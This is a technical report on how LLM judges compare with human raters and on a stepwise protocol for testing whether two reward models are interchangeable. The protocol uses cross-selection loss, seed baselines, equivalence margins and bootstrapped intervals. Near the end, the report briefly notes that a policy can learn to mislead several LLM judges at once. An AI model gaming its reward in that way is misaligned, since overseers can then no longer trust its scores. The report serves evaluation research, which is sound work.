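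The low human alphas may overstate how much the students disagreed. Their grades were within one point of each other 87% of the time on comprehensiveness and 91% on conciseness, but because they gave mostly 4s and 5s, alpha discounts much of that agreement as chance.

Such noisy grades also limit how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with the students' grades. If we treat the students' alpha of 0.09 as the typical correlation between two of them, a judge whose scores matched their shared preference perfectly would have a correlation of √0.09 = 0.30 with one student. Multiplying by the averaging factor raises this to about 0.48 for the mean of all three students. The best judge's 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that its preferences differ from the students'. All six graders also ranked the three prompts in the same order.

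### Where judges match people

On well-defined tasks, LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to assess formulas that other models had proposed for scientific data. Five experts independently assessed a sample of 135 formulas for each question, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

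| Question | Judge and expert majority | Two experts: average | Two experts: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formula match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Does it meet the scientific requirements? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 |
| How much of the hidden law does it recover? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

This comparison favors the judges, because a majority of five experts is a less noisy reference than one expert. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected the same flaw. Against individual experts, the judges had kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 across the three questions, still similar to the experts' agreement with one another. The result for the second question is the least certain, because the judge's 0.82 was at the bottom of the human range even against the majority.

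Huang and colleagues gave their judges almost everything they needed to decide. For the first and third questions, the judge saw the formula to compare against. For the second, it had a checklist and could run code. The results support using such judges for this kind of check, but they are weak evidence of how the judges would grade tone or helpfulness.

### When people disagree

If people disagree about which response is better, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Two people chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Two such judges always agree with each other. So judges can agree with one another and with people more often than people agree among themselves, even if the judges make no mistakes.

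Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurate a judge can be. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. If every pair divides opinion to the same degree, the split is roughly 75 to 25, and the best possible judge would match 75% of individual labels. If people instead agree completely on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible judge would match 63%.

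LLM judges seem to follow human ratings less closely when people disagree or when responses are similarly good, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found for both judges and reward models. Some of that drop is inevitable, since noise makes up more of the variation in ratings when responses are close in quality. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) disputes the earlier paper's better-known claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, but its criticisms don't concern the ratings.

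In Kohli's experiment, disagreement among LLM judges correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (rank correlation 0.30). Ambiguous items don't explain most of the judges' shared errors, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A developer who wants to know where people disagree therefore has to collect several human labels per pair and keep the counts, not just the majority verdict. The developer can then test judges separately on pairs where most people agree and pairs where they are divided. On divided pairs, comparing probabilities makes more sense than comparing verdicts. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that gives A a 60% chance represents them better than one that gives it 95%, even though both pick A.

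A reward model can also represent disagreement directly, as Wang and colleagues showed by replacing the usual single score for each response with a distribution. Their model repeatedly turns random noise into a possible score, and these scores tend to form more separate clusters when annotators disagree more. Such a model could distinguish a response that half of raters would score 9 and half would score 1 from a response that everyone would score 5.

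Both responses average 5, so training on the mean score would still treat them alike. Training on a low quantile would favour the second response, and training on a high quantile would favour the first. The developer has to decide which of these to use, because the ratings don't determine how much weight a dissatisfied minority should have.

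## How can one test whether two reward models are interchangeable?

A team that wants to replace reward model A with reward model B can start with tests that need only scored responses, and train policies only if it plans to use the scores for training. The table lists the steps in order, with the closest published precedent for each.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Name the use and the largest N or KL divergence planned | *Whether or Where?* draws no conclusions beyond the N it tested |
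| Draw prompts from that use, and many responses to each from the policy | Wen and colleagues tested several responses per prompt |
| Compare the two orders within each prompt | Landesberg |
| Compare the top choices | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Have each model score the other's choices | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| If training is planned, train a small policy on each model and score both policies with both models and an outside reference | Wen and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues for the outside reference |

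No published study seems to have applied the whole sequence to a pair of reward models. The name "cross-selection loss", used below for the fifth step, is new.

### Prompts and responses

The prompts should come from the planned use, because a specially built test set can give a different answer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced LLM judges with newer versions from the same family and had both versions score machine learning research proposals. On 48 proposals set aside as test cases, the new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one. On 220 other proposals, the gap was 0.11, which could be chance.

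Each prompt needs at least as many responses as the largest N planned for best-of-N sampling. If two reward models disagree only about a kind of response that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts, a pool of 32 responses has about a 3% chance of containing one.

A claim that two reward models are interchangeable for training should state the KL divergence from the initial policy up to which it holds. Best-of-N sampling produces a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved policies much further than best-of-N did, so close agreement at N = 64 is weak evidence about a long training run.

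Both models then score every response. The team calculates Kendall's tau for each prompt, averages the results, and counts how often the two models give the same response the top score, breaking ties at random. It should also check how often each model's scores tie. In Zhang and Yang's study, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal.

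### Cross-selection loss

Top-choice agreement doesn't show how much a different choice costs, which is what cross-selection loss measures. A chooses the best of N responses, B scores that choice, and

loss = (B's score for its own choice − B's score for A's choice) / (B's score for its own choice − B's score for a random response).

The team averages each of these scores over all prompts before dividing. Suppose B's average score is 0 for a random response, 2.0 for its own top-scored response and 1.2 for A's. The loss is (2.0 − 1.2)/(2.0 − 0) = 0.4, so selecting responses with A instead of B loses 40% of the gain over a random response, as scored by B.

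Landesberg measured "recovery", the share of the gain from perfect selection that a judge's choices capture. Cross-selection loss is one minus recovery, with A as the judge and B's scores in place of the truth. B's scores may be wrong, so a loss of 40% shows that A and B rank responses differently but not which ranking is right.

The prompt constants C(x) and the overall scale of B's scores cancel out of the formula, and only the order of A's scores affects the result. However, prompts on which B's scores vary widely get more weight. To weight all prompts equally, a team can first divide B's scores on each prompt by their standard deviation.

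The loss exceeds 100% if B scores A's choices below random ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result. Judges chose among successive attempts to transcribe a table, and on one of two datasets their choices were worse on average than the first attempt.

The team should calculate the loss in both directions, because the two results can differ greatly.

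| Response | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

B scores response 2 highest, and choosing it loses 1 of a possible gain of 5 on A's scores, or 20%. A scores response 1 highest, but B scores it no higher than a random response, so the loss in that direction is 100%. B also clearly separates two responses that A rates almost equally, a difference that the small loss on A's scores doesn't reveal. If one of them flatters the user and the other doesn't, switching to B could change the tone of the chosen responses while A's scores hardly change.

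The loss also depends on N. In the earlier example with eight responses, B scored A's top response too low and C scored A's bottom response too high. If A's scores are evenly spaced, the losses, measured by A's scores, are as follows.

| N | B chooses | C chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 8 | 29% | 0% |

A test at N = 2 would show no difference between B and C. The team can compute the whole curve with the best-of-N formula from *Whether or Where?*, sorting the pool by the chooser's scores and measuring quality by the other model's scores.

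### The seed baseline

The team should also train A again on the same data with a different random seed and compare the new copy, A′, with A on every measure. A loss of 15% is less striking if retraining A would itself cause a loss of 12%. For the largest summary models of Eisenstein and colleagues, the scores given earlier imply a loss of about 11% when the two copies share a pretraining seed and 24% when they don't.

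Radiologists use the same idea to decide whether a new kind of scan can replace an old one when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains that they measure how often readers agree when all use the old scan. They also measure how often readers agree when one uses the old scan and another uses the new one. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* subtracts the second rate from the first and calls the result the individual equivalence index. For reward models, if A and A′ share a top response on 55% of prompts and A and B do on 50%, the index is 5 percentage points.

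The radiologists also compare the types of disagreement. A and A′ may disagree with no clear pattern, while B consistently chooses longer responses than A does. The team should therefore compare features of the chosen responses, such as length and how often they contain lists or refusals.

If an LLM judge samples its verdicts, a team can do a basic version of this test without retraining by running the judge twice. Zhang and Yang did this and measured how much of the top 30% of proposals changed between runs.

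| Judge update | Changed after the update | Changed when the same version scored twice | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 25% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 4% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 45% | 14 points |

The Qwen and Gemma updates changed the selection by similar amounts, but noise accounted for most of the change for Qwen and almost none of it for Gemma. The Mistral row shows the weakness of the method. The new version gave nearly every proposal the same score, but the update added only 14 points of disagreement because the judges were already so inconsistent. A team should therefore set a limit on the total disagreement as well as on the excess over the baseline.

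The baseline requires retraining a reward model, preferably two or three times, because one copy gives only one sample of the variation between training runs. Changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves out variation from pretraining. If A is a public model whose training data are unavailable, the team can retrain B instead, provided it has B's data.

### A margin fixed in advance

Suppose a test on 50 prompts finds that B's loss is 6 points above the seed baseline, with a 90% interval from −4 to 16 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but B's loss could still be 16 points above the baseline. If models passed whenever the difference wasn't significant, a team could get almost any model to pass by testing it on too few prompts.

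An equivalence test treats the models as different unless the data show that they match. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would accept, and B passes only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin of zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes this as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the interval. With a margin of 5 points, the result above fails, but an interval from −1 to 3 points would pass.

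For cross-selection loss, only the upper end matters, because it is not a problem if B matches A better than A′ does. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* used a one-sided test of this kind for hip X-rays. The study set a margin of 3° beforehand and required the upper confidence bound on the variability added by switching views to fall below it.

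The margin should reflect how much of the gain from A's choices the team would give up for B's advantages, such as lower cost. The team must set it before seeing the results, because anyone can pick a margin that the results satisfy once the test is finished. Zhang and Yang calculated some of their bounds from the data, so they describe them as ruling out large effects rather than establishing equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model matched the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

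Passing also means little if the test couldn't have detected a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by creating differences of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned two language models on medical advice with varying shares of harmful advice and checked whether the test detected the differences. A team comparing reward models could retrain A after relabelling 10% of its pairs to favour the longer response, then confirm that the altered copy fails.

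One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers showed no change until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as that share grew. A team that sometimes turns off an LLM judge's reasoning to save money should therefore test the judge both ways. Kaplan also found that an overall score did not reveal changes concentrated in a few traits, a reason to report results separately for each kind of prompt.

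### How many prompts?

With 400 prompts, a top-choice agreement of 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or about 5 percentage points. With 16 responses per prompt, there are 120 pairs per prompt and 48,000 in all, so the margin for pairwise agreement would be only about 0.4 points if the pairs were independent.

Response pairs aren't independent, because pairs from one prompt share responses, and two models may disagree about a whole kind of request. If agreement varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the true margin of error is about 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions made some standard errors more than three times as large.

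The team can address this problem by resampling prompts, a form of bootstrapping. It draws 400 prompts at random from its 400, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses and scores for each. It recalculates every measure, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the middle 90% of the results as the interval. The same method works for cross-selection loss, whose ratio has no simple error formula. If several prompts are versions of the same question, the team should draw them as a group, as Kaplan did with six paraphrases of each question. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups.

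Cross-selection loss can be less precise than top-choice agreement. With 5,000 prompts, Landesberg's estimate of recovery was 21%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. With 400 prompts, the interval would be about 3.5 times as wide, from roughly 13% to 29%.

Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · s / m)²,

where m is the margin and s is the standard deviation of the difference on one item. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. Suppose that on 30% of prompts, exactly one of B and A′ shares A's top response. Then s = √0.3 = 0.55, and a margin of 5 points requires 742 prompts. A margin of 10 points requires only 186, and 400 prompts are enough for a margin of about 7. If B really does add some disagreement, the team needs more.

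A team may find that A and B are interchangeable only up to some N. If it tests many values of N and reports the largest that passes, that value may have passed by luck. As in *Whether or Where?*, the team should choose N using half of the prompts, then run the equivalence test at only that N on the other half. That second half must contain the required number of prompts by itself.

### Training a small policy on each model

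Two reward models can pass every test described so far and still train different policies. In the earlier example with three responses, Models 1 and 2 rank the responses identically, so the cross-selection loss is zero in both directions at every N, yet the two models trained different policies.

Before training a policy with A, the team can use the existing pool of responses to estimate, with little compute, how B would rate that policy. The team weights each response by exp(score/β), using A's scores, and calculates the weighted average of B's scores. Wang and colleagues use a similar calculation to design rewards. The estimate is unreliable when one or two responses have most of the weight, and it can't account for responses that appear only later in training.

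The full test trains two copies of the same small policy, one on reward model A and the other on B, with the same prompts and settings. Both reward models and an outside reference then score responses from both trained policies. The figures below are invented and show gains over the starting policy.

| Policy trained on | Gain by A's scores | Gain by B's scores | Gain by the outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
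| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Under A's scores, training on B brings 2.4/3.0 = 80% of the gain from training on A. Under B's scores, training on A brings 1.5/2.5 = 60% of the gain from training on B. These are normalised drop ratios calculated in both directions. Both policies show large gains under both A and B, but the outside reference gives the policy trained on A a much higher score.

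The reference should share as little as possible with A and B, including training data. Human ratings of a few hundred responses are better than another model's scores, and someone on the team should read a sample, since a policy can learn to mislead several LLM judges at once.

The team should compare the policies at several points in training and at similar KL divergences, so that a reward model with larger score gaps doesn't look different only because it moves the policy faster. As a baseline, it also needs to train policies on A′ and repeat the run on A with a new training seed, because resampling prompts doesn't capture the variation between runs. Two or three runs per reward model can reveal a large difference but are too few to establish equivalence. A small policy may also respond to a reward model differently from the policy the team plans to deploy.

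### Which measure to report

If a team keeps only responses above a fixed score, adjusting the scale can partly correct a shift in all the scores. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with the stricter GPT-5.5, 33% of proposals received a different verdict at the cut-off. Refitting the scale on their test cases reduced this to 19%.

| Use | Measure to report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping responses above a fixed score | Share of responses that only one model keeps | Different preferences among the responses both keep |
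| Labelling given pairs for DPO | Pairwise agreement within prompts, and how often each model ties | Which disagreements affect training most; responses the policy writes later |
| Best-of-N | Cross-selection loss in both directions at each N, and top-choice agreement | Failures at a larger N; errors that both models share |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores of policies trained on each model, from both models and an outside reference | Effects on larger policies or in longer runs; errors the reference shares |
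| Ranking whole chatbots | Kendall's tau between the two rankings of chatbots | Disagreement on single responses; bias towards chatbots not in the test |
| Checking another model's scores | Kappa on errors, using human labels | Shared errors on kinds of response that the labels don't cover |
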